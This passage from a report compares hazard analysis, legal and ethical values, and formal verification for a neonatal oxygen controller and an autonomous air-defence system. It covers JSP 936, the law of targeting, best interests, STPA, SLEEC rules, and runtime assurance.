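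The instruction to make good effects outweigh bad ones is harder to apply. No lethal weapon could satisfy it for each group separately, because the target gains nothing. The ministry presumably means that the good effects across all the groups together should outweigh the bad, but then a large enough benefit to the base could outweigh the deaths of a few civilians, even if they were attacked deliberately. Only a separate rule can prohibit such an attack, and JSP 936 refers teams to legal advisers on the law. The second part of the policy, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, gives more detailed guidance, but Dstl's *Supporting Resources* notes that it is not currently public.

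JSP 936 also changes what a hazard log has to contain. A hazard log is a running record of a system's hazards and what people have done about them. The Department of Defense requires its contractors to record at least each hazard and its status, the mishaps it could cause, the risk assessments, the protective measures considered and chosen, proof that those measures work, and any decisions to accept risk. That minimum does not include who would be hurt or whether anyone intended the harm.

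A team following JSP 936 needs both. It could write the intended effect and its limits at the top of the log, for example "destroy aircraft that are attacking this base, until they can no longer attack", and treat injury beyond those limits as a possible harm. Without written limits, a careless team could classify almost any death as an intended effect. The team also needs to assess the automatic mode separately, because the Ministry of Defence requires an impact analysis for every mode.

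### The law of targeting

Those limits come mostly from the law of war. The main text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Britain has ratified it. The United States has not, but it accepts the protocol's basic principles of targeting as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

Distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, allows a force to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions, in Article 57, require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, choose means and methods that reduce incidental harm, and call the attack off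 if the target turns out to be civilian. The Protocol's rules on civilians deal mainly with people on land, so customary law is the main protection for an airliner in flight.

These rules handle the farmer's case better than the word "unintentional" does. The commander has to judge whether the expected harm to the village is excessive compared with saving the barracks, and whether another battery could hit the drone over empty ground. The commander does not have to decide whether a foreseen death is intended.

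Enemy forces have legal protection too. Article 42 forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, although it does not protect airborne troops. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) ask whether a system that recognises human targets can tell that someone is wounded, surrendering or out of action. They want developers to keep a register of every autonomous capability in a weapon, listing each capability's uses and risks, and questions for each stage from design to deployment. For air defence, the register would have to include whether the software can tell a parachute from a small drone.

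The law of targeting gives almost no protection to a force's own side. If the system shoots down a friendly aircraft by mistake, the crew's deaths do not breach the principle of distinction, because the crew are combatants. A team that identified hazards only from the law could miss friendly fire, which has been one of the main worries about automatic air defence, so the team also needs the ordinary idea of a mishap.

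### The best interests of the child and the harm threshold

In paediatrics, the usual standard is the best interests of the child. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes those interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. English law goes further in the Children Act 1989, which requires a court deciding how a child should be brought up to treat the child's welfare as paramount. Judges also use the best interests standard to settle disputes between parents and doctors over treatment.

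The main rival to the best-interests standard is the harm threshold. The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that the state should overrule parents only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. Parents have other children, limited money and their own beliefs, and no family does what is best for one child every time. Critics reply that "serious harm" is as vague as "best interests", and that a doctor can use a threshold to decide when to intervene but not what to aim for. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, argued that English judges should apply a threshold of significant harm before overruling them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and kept to best interests.

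Suppose parents don't want the oxygen controller and ask nurses to adjust the oxygen by hand. The large trial described earlier found no clear difference in babies' outcomes, so neither standard gives the hospital much reason to overrule them. The standards differ more over the controller's settings. If doctors know of a better saturation range for a particular baby, the best-interests standard treats leaving the baby on a merely tolerable range as a failing, while the harm threshold does so only if the added risk is serious. A manufacturer who applies the best-interests standard will therefore have a longer hazard log.

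The best-interests standard gives less guidance when two babies need the same nurse. Proportionality allows a commander to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, but a doctor has no similar permission to give one baby worse care because another would benefit. Yet every ward has to divide its nurses' time. If the controller slightly increased the risk to the baby connected to it but freed a nurse to save the baby in the next cot, a standard designed around one child would not settle whether to use the controller.

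### STPA: a method that asks the stakeholders

Nancy Leveson and others at MIT developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards. The naval sensor project described earlier used it as one of its two techniques. STPA covers malfunctions, but its main attraction is that it also finds ways accidents can happen when every part works as designed.

The analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they would find unacceptable and list the system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, both people and software, that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if a controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for possible causes of each of these failures.

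The questions about commands apply to both machines. The oxygen controller might fail to raise the oxygen when the baby needs it, raise it because of a loose sensor, raise it too late, or keep it high after the baby has recovered. The air-defence system might fail to fire at a missile, fire at an airliner, fire so late that the wreckage hits the base, or keep firing after the attacker's crew have bailed out. An analyst with little knowledge of medicine or war could produce most of this list.

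The same analyst could not choose which losses to consider. The method depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and people who commission a weapon are unlikely to consult the enemy. If they list only the loss of the base, friendly aircraft and civilian lives, the analysis will never identify shooting at an enemy pilot who is parachuting as a hazard, however carefully they carry out the later steps.

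Past uses of STPA are good evidence that it can find unsafe commands in both military and medical systems, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle a system whose purpose includes killing someone. In 2006 Steven Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard described its use on the American missile-defence system, where analysts looked for ways an interceptor could launch by accident. Nobody wants an accidental launch, and the interceptor's intended target is a missile without a crew. In 2016 Todd Pawlicki and colleagues applied STPA to radiotherapy, which injures patients on purpose but for their own good.

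### PRAISE: medical ethics applied to a weapon

The University of York's PRAISE is an argument pattern for showing that a system is ethically acceptable. It takes its main principles from medical ethics and uses a driverless taxi service as its example. Habli, a co-author, reproduces the pattern. One branch is for showing that the system benefits its beneficiaries (beneficence), another that it does no unjustified harm to those exposed to risk (non-maleficence), and a third that it does not unduly restrict people's control over their own lives (respect for autonomy). The top claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and restrictions are fairly distributed among everyone affected (justice).

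The pattern suits the oxygen controller well. The baby receives most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, nurses benefit too, and parents can speak for the baby.

The beneficence branch covers only the beneficiaries, so a developer can list the people on the base and leave out the pilot whom the weapon shoots down. Non-maleficence excludes only unjustified harm, so the developer can cite the law of targeting. The argument is weakest at the top, where the developer has to eliminate problematic combinations of roles to show that the distribution is fair. Someone who bears a deadly risk without benefit or consent is surely in one of those combinations, and the weapon's purpose puts an attacking pilot in that position.

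A developer could leave the pilot out of the list of people affected, but that would conflict with JSP 936. Another answer is that the pilot's own state accepted the rules of war, which protect its forces too. This argument is serious, and the state's acceptance might count as a kind of representation, since Habli allows trusted representatives to take part in risk decisions on behalf of those affected. But the argument comes from the ethics of war, not from PRAISE, and a developer could fill in the pattern without it and leave the main question unanswered.

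### A short hazard log for each system

The illustrative logs below leave out the risk ratings and protective measures that real logs need, and add the people at risk and the value that determines how to treat each hazard.

The oxygen controller's intended effect is to keep the baby's blood oxygen within the range chosen by the unit, with fewer adjustments by nurses.

| Hazard | Who could suffer, and how | Harm under ISO 14971? | Value that decides |
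|---|---|---|---|
| The controller raises the oxygen because a loose sensor reads too low | The baby: eye damage from too much oxygen | Yes | Best interests |
| The controller holds its range perfectly, but the range is wrong for this baby | The baby: death, bowel disease or eye disease | Yes, although nothing has malfunctioned | Best interests; a harm threshold would require a serious added risk |
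| The controller keeps raising the oxygen as a lung infection worsens, so the readings look normal | The baby: late treatment | Yes | Best interests |
| Managers cut staff because the controller saves time | Other babies: slower help | Yes, if the maker looks beyond the baby using the device | Fairness between patients |
| Staff switch the controller on against the parents' wishes | The parents: loss of their say | No, unless someone's health suffers | Parents' authority |

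The air-defence system is intended to destroy missiles, drones and aircraft attacking the base, within the commander's limits, and to stop once they can no longer attack. Destroying an attacking aircraft may kill its crew.

| Hazard | Who could suffer, and how | Mishap or civilian harm under MIL-STD-882E? | Value that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software classifies an airliner as a missile | Passengers and crew: death | Mishap; also civilian harm during hostilities | Distinction and precautions |
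| The software classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile | Friendly aircrew: death | Mishap | Duty to the force's own members |
| The system does not fire at an incoming missile | People on the base: death or injury | Probably a mishap, although the enemy intends it | Duty to the force's own members |
| The system hits a real attacker above a village | Villagers: death or injury from wreckage | Civilian harm during hostilities; arguably a mishap | Proportionality and precautions |
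| The system fires at the attacker's crew after they bail out | Enemy aircrew: death | Mishap if nobody intended it; not civilian harm | Protection of people parachuting from an aircraft in distress |

Both developers could use the same columns, and a reviewer from either field could follow the other's log. The entries about sensing errors are also similar, since a loose oxygen sensor and a misleading radar return both cause a machine to act on false information. But the values are not interchangeable. The principle of distinction does not help on a ward, where everyone is protected, and an air-defence crew cannot act in the best interests of a pilot it is shooting at. In both logs, the hazards that need the most discussion are those that a search for faults would miss because the machine works as designed, such as the unsuitable oxygen range and the interception over the village.

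### "Safe to operate itself safely"

The Royal Navy divides assurance between equipment and people. *Operating itself safely* (2025), by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues at Cranfield University and in the Navy, illustrates this with a handgun. Design and maintenance certificates show that the gun is safe to operate, and training certificates show that the soldier can operate it safely, which includes judging when to pull the trigger. If software inside the weapon decides when to fire, that judgement belongs to the equipment, and the two kinds of certificate overlap. Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind, stating that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

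In the conference paper *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe a method with layers of assurance that extend from individual computations through the training data and the operating environment to the effects on real communities. A project would pass through six steps, from preparing the organisation to disposing of the system, with a decision along the way about whether the system needs to be autonomous at all. A new weapon would receive only interim accreditation. Full accreditation would follow a long record of safe use, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time.

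The proposal identifies a real gap, because nobody trains or examines the software as an instructor trains a soldier. But it does not say how to examine the software's judgement about targets. Spayne and colleagues include compliance with humanitarian law in their definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but none of their layers or steps tests distinction or proportionality. For wider social effects, they draw on a European checklist for trustworthy AI that includes privacy, diversity and explainability.

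An example from Spayne and colleagues shows why the missing test matters. A fire breaks out on a warship, and an AI system calculates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put it out nor escape before it reaches a fuel leak. The system seals them in and removes the oxygen, which kills them and saves the ship. Spayne and colleagues note that a human chief engineer might have done the same, and that someone may have to justify the decision in court. Certifying that this system operates itself safely would require a judgement about whose lives it may sacrifice. The proposal is still at an early stage. The project's web page, Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely*, describes a framework that has been refined through 20 interviews and is being tested in workshops.

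### A safety case or a legal review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Because these reviews already check weapons against the law, someone has to decide whether the safety case should also cover lawful targeting.

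The evidence is a strong reason to include it, because lawyers can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish an airliner from a missile without knowing how often, and in what conditions, the software confuses them. The safety engineers will have measured that already. Software also changes after approval, and a team that keeps its safety case up to date will notice changes that a single review would miss. The law firm Burges Salmon reads JSP 936 as meant to make legal and ethical compliance part of AI assurance, which others might treat as a separate or purely advisory exercise.

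There are also good reasons for a separate review. Engineers are not qualified to interpret treaties, and a project team has an interest in a favourable answer. A safety case is an argument that risks are acceptable, usually after weighing the cost of reducing them further, but no saving can make a deliberate attack on civilians acceptable. But neither engineers nor lawyers can settle proportionality years in advance, because it depends on the military advantage expected from a particular attack.

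It is better to keep the legal review separate and use it to set requirements for the safety case. Lawyers would state whom and what the system may attack and which precautions it must allow. Engineers would turn these into requirements, measure how well the system meets them, and return the results to the lawyers before approval and after every significant change. The commander would still judge proportionality when activating the system, using the engineers' figures on matters such as where wreckage is likely to fall. If the lawyers and engineers each assumed that the other group had covered distinction, both the legal review and the safety case could omit the risk to the airliner.

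A children's hospital can divide the work in a similar way. Clinicians and parents decide what is in a baby's interests, or a court does if they can't agree, and the manufacturer shows that the controller can deliver it.

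## Turning a sector's values into properties that can be checked

Clinicians can agree that a baby needs enough oxygen but not too much, and military lawyers can agree that an air-defence system must spare civilians. An engineer can't test a machine against either statement until someone rewrites it as a checkable property. The two sectors can use the same notation to write these properties and the same software to check them, but each has to decide for itself what terms like "enough oxygen" or "spare civilians" mean.

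### One template for two machines

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. *DeepSTL* (2021) describes a version called signal temporal logic, for machines that react to measurements. Two of its operators are enough here. "Always", written G, means that a statement is true at every moment. "Within t seconds", written F[0,t], means that it becomes true at some point in the next t seconds. With an arrow for "if … then", they make a template:

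G (condition → F[0,t] response)

In words: always, if the condition holds, then the response follows within t seconds. An engineer could fill in the template for the two example systems as follows, with an invented time limit for the first:

- Always, if the baby's oxygen is too low, then within ten seconds the controller raises the oxygen in the breathing gas.
- Always, if an object that the system was treating as hostile turns out to carry protected people, then within t seconds the system breaks off the engagement.

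Phrases such as "oxygen too low", "hostile" and "protected" are predicates, which are either true or false at any given moment. The checking software needs no information about medicine or war. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) works through a check on a model of the heart, where the lower chambers must activate between 180 and 240 milliseconds after the upper ones. In the example, the upper chambers activate at 625 milliseconds and the lower ones at about 835, which is within the required window of 805 to 865, so the rule holds. An engineer could run the same kind of check on a recording of oxygen readings or radar tracks.

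A recording covers only one run of the machine. To cover every run, engineers use model checking, in which software explores all the sequences of events that can occur in a mathematical model of the system. The software either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps by which the system could break it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls the method "garbage-in, garbage-out" because the result is only as accurate as the model and the rule. Writing them is also the slowest part of the work.

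When chance plays a large part, engineers can instead simulate many runs and estimate how often a rule holds. *SENTIL* (2026) reports such a check on an automatic insulin pump, which is much like the oxygen controller. The software checked 1,000 simulated days, with varying meals and patients, in 4.3 minutes.

Formal methods are already used across sectors. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists temporal logic among the methods researchers used to check whether a pilotless aircraft follows the rules of the air and to state the safety rules of a domestic robot. Nothing in the logic would prevent a weapons developer and a neonatal device maker from using the same tool.

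They would each have to settle their own predicates. Few people would dispute whether a heart chamber has activated, but "too low" depends on what low oxygen does to premature babies and on which harms matter most, while "protected" depends on the law of war. They would also have to define each predicate in terms of something the machine can measure, such as a saturation reading or a classifier's output, and the measurement may be wrong.

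A badly chosen predicate can make a rule trivially true. If the air-defence software never recognises that an object carries protected people, the rule's condition never holds, so the system can't break the rule. A model checker will then verify the rule even if the system shoots down airliners. An oxygen controller could pass in the same way if its maker defined "too low" as below 50%. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar problem in air traffic control, where software could keep all aircraft safely apart by grounding them. They want regulators to state how much traffic such a system must handle, so that it can't meet its safety rule by doing nothing.

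### What a saturation range decides

Suppose a baby's oxygen reading is 88%. The controller should leave the oxygen supply unchanged if the unit's target is 85–89%, but increase it if the target is 91–95%. An engineer can prove that the controller follows its rule for either target, and only the target range in the proof changes.

That number matters a great deal for the babies. *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) combines the results of the trials mentioned earlier, which compared these two targets in infants born before 28 weeks. The last column below converts the combined results into differences per 1,000 babies, with the margin of error in brackets.

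| Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% | Effect of the lower target, per 1,000 babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by about two years | 484 of 2,433 (19.9%) | 418 of 2,440 (17.1%) | 28 more (6 to 50 more) |
| Eye disease that needed treatment | 220 of 2,020 (10.9%) | 308 of 2,065 (14.9%) | 40 fewer (20 to 61 fewer) |
| Bowel disease that led to surgery or death | 227 of 2,464 (9.2%) | 170 of 2,465 (6.9%) | 23 more (8 to 38 more) |
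| Death or major disability (main outcome) | 1,191 of 2,228 (53.5%) | 1,150 of 2,229 (51.6%) | 17 more (13 fewer to 46 more) |

The last row suggests that the choice makes no clear difference, but for that outcome the researchers counted a baby who dies the same as a baby who survives but needs hearing aids. Anyone who thinks death is much worse will look at the first row. A measure of success can therefore involve a value judgement, just as a target can.

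Severe loss of sight was about equally common in both groups. The lower target therefore seems to reduce eye treatments at the expense of more deaths and bowel disease, a trade-off most people would refuse. Official advice also favors the higher target. Almudares and colleagues report recommended ranges of 90–95% in the United States and 90–94% in Europe. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* recommends 90–95% only until 36 weeks from the start of the pregnancy, so a careful engineer would specify when the range stops applying.

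The evidence still leaves room for disagreement. The difference in deaths would no longer be statistically significant if Askie and colleagues corrected for testing 16 secondary outcomes, although they consider it the best available guide. Milder sight problems may appear as the children grow up. The researchers also warn against applying the results in places that can't screen for eye disease and treat it, where the higher target might blind more children. *Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants*, a survey of 193 European units, found 40 different target ranges, and Almudares and colleagues cite 43 in 170 American units.

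Doctors have made bad choices before about how much oxygen to give premature babies. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review of the history, describes how generous oxygen in the 1940s led to an epidemic of blindness among these babies. A trial then found that restricting oxygen halved the blinding eye disease with almost no difference in deaths (22% against 21%), and hospitals restricted oxygen for decades. One later estimate was that 16 babies died for every case of blindness prevented. If automatic controllers had existed then, a manufacturer could have proved that its controller kept perfectly to the restricted level, even though that level may have been causing deaths.

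Even the meaning of "88%" depends on the equipment. To hide from staff which target each baby had, the researchers altered the oximeters so that everyone aimed for a displayed reading of 88–92%, which was three points too high for one group and three too low for the other. During the trials, the oximeters' calibration software also turned out to be flawed, and three of the five trials switched to a corrected version. With the original software, the risk of death was 6% higher for the lower target, which could easily be chance. With the corrected software, it was 38% higher. The investigators have argued over whether the software explains why the two results differ. A threshold from a trial therefore applies to the instrument that the trial used, and engineers may need to adjust it for another.

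A range also leaves out how long and how often a baby is outside it. *Beyond oxygen targets* (2026) argues that the stability of a baby's oxygen and the total exposure over time may also affect the eyes. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time that a statement is true, because brief episodes of low blood sugar can be dangerous if they happen too often. An engineer could use this operator to require that a baby's oxygen be in range for at least 50 minutes of every hour. But someone would still have to choose the 50 minutes, and the trials above compared target ranges, not patterns of exposure.

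No proof can choose the range, because nothing in the logic ranks a death against an eye operation.

### Three layers of decision

Fisher and colleagues designed a certification framework for autonomous systems in any sector. It divides a system's decisions into three layers:

- Reactions are fast physical adjustments, such as those of an autopilot.
- Rules cover normal situations that somebody has foreseen, such as the rules of the air.
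- Principles guide the system when the rules don't fit or when following them would be worse than breaking them. Pilots call this airmanship.

The division exists because each layer needs different evidence. Engineers can use control theory and testing for the reactions, and model checking for the rules. Methods for principles are much less mature. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing that layer, though researchers had applied model checking to a few ethical decisions. In one case, researchers gave a pilotless aircraft a simple ranking of bad outcomes for situations its rules did not cover, and checked that its choices followed the ranking.

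The framework includes seven examples: a robot vacuum cleaner, a share-trading system, a driverless train, a pilotless aircraft, a self-driving car, a software assistant and a home-help robot. The vacuum cleaner hardly needs principles, because it can switch itself off whenever something goes wrong. The home-help robot needs all three layers, since it may be responsible for someone's health. Fisher and colleagues don't expect the trading system to have a principles layer, because it has to act too quickly to use one.

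None of the seven is a weapon or a system for children. Military drones appear only in a list of things that people call unmanned aircraft, and the main worry in that example is an aircraft falling on someone. The layers still fit both of this report's systems. The oxygen controller calculates corrections (reactions) and keeps to the unit's range (rules), and a nurse or doctor can apply the principles when a baby's condition falls outside the rules. The air-defence system is harder to fit because it has the time pressure of the trading system, but its unusual cases may involve a passenger airliner. If there is no time to apply principles during an attack, people have to apply them beforehand, when they write the rules and when the commander decides whether to switch the system on.

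Fisher and colleagues also suggest a way to find unwritten requirements. If a machine takes over licensed work, its developers should study what the licence tests and what the examiners take for granted. Nobody tests whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off. No nursing exam asks whether a nurse would notice that a baby had turned blue while the monitor showed a normal reading, but a controller that relies on one sensor would miss the colour change. The method could work equally well for an air-defence operator, though it would produce a different list of requirements.

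The framework is good for sorting requirements, but it does not help a developer choose between values. Fisher and colleagues say that a reliable system makes good decisions, but they leave it to others to define a good decision.

A later project shows how proofs can be used in an assurance case, and how a value can be built in unnoticed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one dose rate the robot slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for recovery. The team checked the model formally and built a tool that rewrites parts of the assurance case whenever certain results change. The description gives the two dose rates only as symbols, so another team could use its own numbers.

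But the robot also ignores its operators once it has slowed down or stopped, to prevent unsafe commands. That may be sensible for a robot alone in a radioactive building. A hospital would reject it, because nurses must be able to override the oxygen controller, and an armed force would want its operator to be able to stop an attack. Anyone who copied the whole design, and not just the method, would also adopt its judgement about operator control.

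### SLEEC rules and the conflicts between them

Researchers at York and elsewhere use the name SLEEC for rules that turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns into instructions a machine can follow. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process for this. A team first lists what the machine can sense and do, then writes the rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and others. It then checks the rules against one another, builds them into the machine, and verifies that the machine obeys them.

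To turn a principle into a rule, the team chooses a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle. For example, asking for a person's agreement can stand in for respect for autonomy if the machine can recognise a spoken yes or no. The rules use the "when … then … within …" template from the start of this section, plus an "unless" clause that gives exceptions and can name a different response for each.

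The main example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The researchers developed its tasks with a Spanish centre for Alzheimer's disease. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call the emergency services within two minutes.
- When the user is lying on the floor, call them within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

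Rules that look reasonable individually can still conflict. If the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, the robot must call before the third minute ends but must not call until the fourth ends. Software can find such conflicts by translating the rules into logic and searching for a situation in which no behaviour satisfies them all.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but the robot then has to respect a refusal for only one minute after any fall, even when there is no fire. An exception for fire would protect the user's wishes better, and the researchers do give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how to build the robot. The software can report that two rules clash, but people have to decide which value takes priority and whether a repair is fair.

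A second tool automatically found a problem in the fall rule. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help when the user needed it most. The fix is to let a refusal block the call only if the user is responsive, so this rule about a value now also requires sensors and software that can detect responsiveness.

The second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks for two kinds of conflict, redundant rules, rules so strict that the machine can't do its job, and harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025). People have to describe the harmful behaviour first, so the tool can't discover a harm that nobody has thought of. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applied it to a system that monitors a patient's vital signs. The tool found that if the patient limited their consent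 to tracking during an outing, the system could neither continue nor stop without breaking a rule. Much the same problem would arise if parents withdrew their consent while an oxygen controller was running.

Both example systems could have conflicts that these tools would find. A rule to raise a baby's oxygen whenever it is too low conflicts with a rule never to exceed a certain oxygen concentration without a nurse's approval. A rule to engage every incoming missile conflicts with a rule never to fire while a friendly aircraft is in the way. The same search would find both conflicts, but a neonatologist would have to resolve the first, and a commander and a military lawyer the second.

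The SLEEC researchers do not seem to have tried this. Calinescu and colleagues survey the methods and tools without mentioning a weapon or a device for children, and the examples above involve adults who can speak for themselves. A baby can't agree or refuse, so the proxy for autonomy would have to be the parents' consent, which can conflict with the baby's interests in a way that an adult's own consent does not. Weapons raise a more basic difficulty. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not determine its overall objectives. That is fine for a care robot, whose purpose hardly anyone disputes, but a team could write excellent SLEEC rules for a weapon without asking whether the people it is meant to kill are lawful targets.

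The process at least allows for failure. Calinescu and colleagues say the project should stop if the people involved can't agree on the rules, or if the machine is no longer useful once it obeys them. They count stopping as a good result.

### Proportionality and best interests

Some values are much harder to turn into properties that can be checked. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes distinction and proportionality as "fundamentally difficult to assess", and therefore difficult to turn into constraints on a weapon. Better sensors and classifiers have since made parts of distinction easier, such as telling one type of aircraft from another, but they help much less with proportionality.

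Proportionality is easy to write as a formula: always, if the system attacks, then the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. But nobody knows how to calculate whether the formula is true. Lives and military advantage have no common unit. Both sides of the comparison are predictions, and the advantage may depend on a battle plan that the weapon has no access to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law also requires a new judgement for each attack.

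A child's best interests are hard to formalise for a different reason. The good and bad effects being compared fall on one person, but almost anything about that child could matter, including other illnesses, pain and family life, and an engineer has to fix the list of inputs in advance. The trials offer only limited help because, as Askie and colleagues point out, their results are averages and the effect on a particular baby may differ.

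Developers have three main ways around the problem. One is to use a proxy, as the saturation range is for a baby's best interests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets, takes a military proxy from American practice, the "Non-combatant Casualty Value", which is a numerical threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A machine can compare an estimate of harm with that threshold, so engineers can check whether the machine stays within the limit.

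A fixed limit on casualties is a poor substitute for proportionality. A limit of three would allow an attack that kills two civilians for a trivial gain, which may be unlawful, and rule out one that kills four to save hundreds, which may be lawful. It is safer to use the limit as the point at which the system must stop and refer the decision to someone senior, without presuming that an attack below it is acceptable.

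Researchers can test medical proxies against what happens to patients. When the large trial of oxygen controllers found no clear benefit to babies, it cast doubt on time in range as a proxy, and researchers can now look for a better one. No trial can measure whether civilian deaths in an attack were excessive, because people who agree on the number of dead may still disagree about whether the attack was justified. A method that relies heavily on proxies will therefore suit a hospital better than an air-defence unit.

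Another way is to leave the judgement to a person and formalise only that person's part in the decision. The property becomes "always, if the system fires, then a commander's authorisation is in force", or "always, if the target range changes, then a doctor has approved the change". Both are easy to check. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) suggests that proportionality will involve some form of human control, since someone has to weigh the threat against the risks of responding to it in each situation.

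The weakness of this approach is that a proof can show that somebody gave permission, but not that they had the time or information to decide well. A doctor who sets a saturation range can watch the baby for hours and adjust the range. The commander of an air-defence system in automatic mode has to judge beforehand what harm the attacks over a whole period of operation are likely to cause.

The last way is to restrict the operating context so that the hard question seldom comes up. A commander might allow automatic mode only where there is no civilian air traffic and wreckage would fall into the sea. A hospital might use the controller only for babies who resemble those in the trials. Almudares and colleagues explain that babies with high blood pressure in the lungs may need more oxygen than usual, while those with severe eye disease should not be given high levels. A unit could therefore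 keep both groups on manual control.

Restricting the conditions in which a system may be used lets engineers prove the most, because they can formalise the boundary. But someone still has to show that the system or the staff will notice when conditions cross it. Restriction also withholds the system from some of the people who might benefit, since the excluded babies may be those who need the most adjustments, and a base excluded for its busy airspace may be the one under attack.

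For air defence, it makes sense to restrict the context of use first, let a commander judge the remaining cases, and use numerical limits only as a prompt to stop. The oxygen controller can rely more on its proxy if doctors can set a different range for a baby unlike those in the trials.

### Justifying the translation

A proof of the wrong property can look more convincing than a test of the right one. AMLAS guards against this at its requirements stage. Paterson and colleagues require a written justification that explains the difficulties of translating the component's requirements into requirements for the model, and a separate claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's. The team must support that claim with evidence beyond showing that the model meets its own requirements.

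AMLAS applies this demand to a translation between two technical documents. The demand would be just as useful one step earlier, where people turn a value into a safety requirement, and for systems that don't learn. The table shows what a short justification might contain for one property of each example system.

| Part of the justification | Oxygen controller | Air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
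| Value | Best interests of the child | Protection of civilians |
| Property | Always, if the reading is below 90%, then within ten seconds the controller raises the oxygen | Always, if the software can't rule out that an object is civilian, then within t seconds the system blocks an attack on it |
| Reason for the predicate | More babies died with a target of 85–89% than with 91–95% | The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target |
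| What the property leaves out | How often and for how long the oxygen is low; babies who need another range; faulty readings | People under the falling wreckage; the risk that the software is so cautious that the base has no defence |
| Who should review it | Neonatologists, nurses and parents | Military lawyers, commanders and air traffic specialists |

The two columns share only their structure, but it is worth using in both sectors. The row on what the property leaves out may be the most useful, because it gives a reviewer something specific to object to. It also shows the next team which parts of the value still need another property, a person's judgement or a tighter operating context.

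Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to support the claim that a translation is valid. Experts can review the new requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe the results. Simulation has limits in both sectors. Engineers can measure how long a simulated baby's oxygen stays in range, but not whether the child will later be able to see. They can also count how often a system holds its fire in a simulated attack, but that doesn't establish whether the expected harm was proportionate. Most of the support for the claim therefore has to come from expert review.

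That is a problem because few people understand both the notation and the value. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training can write SLEEC rules but have trouble interpreting the counterexamples that the checking software produces, and offers a language model to explain them. Calinescu and colleagues say that lawyers and ethicists ask for things that engineers can't build, and that engineers miss fine distinctions in those requests. A doctor or military lawyer who approves a formula without being able to read it has not reviewed it. A shared methodology should therefore require the team to explain every property in plain words, with examples that satisfy it and examples that break it, before anyone signs the justification.

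## Choosing what the system does when it is unsure, and who can take over

A machine can pass every check on its stated properties and still meet a situation that nobody modelled, such as a loose sensor or an aircraft whose transponder has failed. Its developer has to decide beforehand what the machine will do in such a situation and who can take over.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates and switching to a simpler controller before it can do harm. Engineers use it when the main controller is too complex to prove safe, for instance because it learned from data. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version, called Simplex, in 2001. The design has four parts:

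- The primary controller does the normal work, although nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The monitor tracks the state of the system and predicts where it is heading.
- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove or test thoroughly. It usually does the job less well, but it keeps the system out of danger.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

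The switching rule depends on what the backup can do. A state is recoverable if the backup could keep the system safe from there. At each check, the monitor computes every state the system could reach before the next check if the primary stays in charge. The primary continues only if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the backup takes over.

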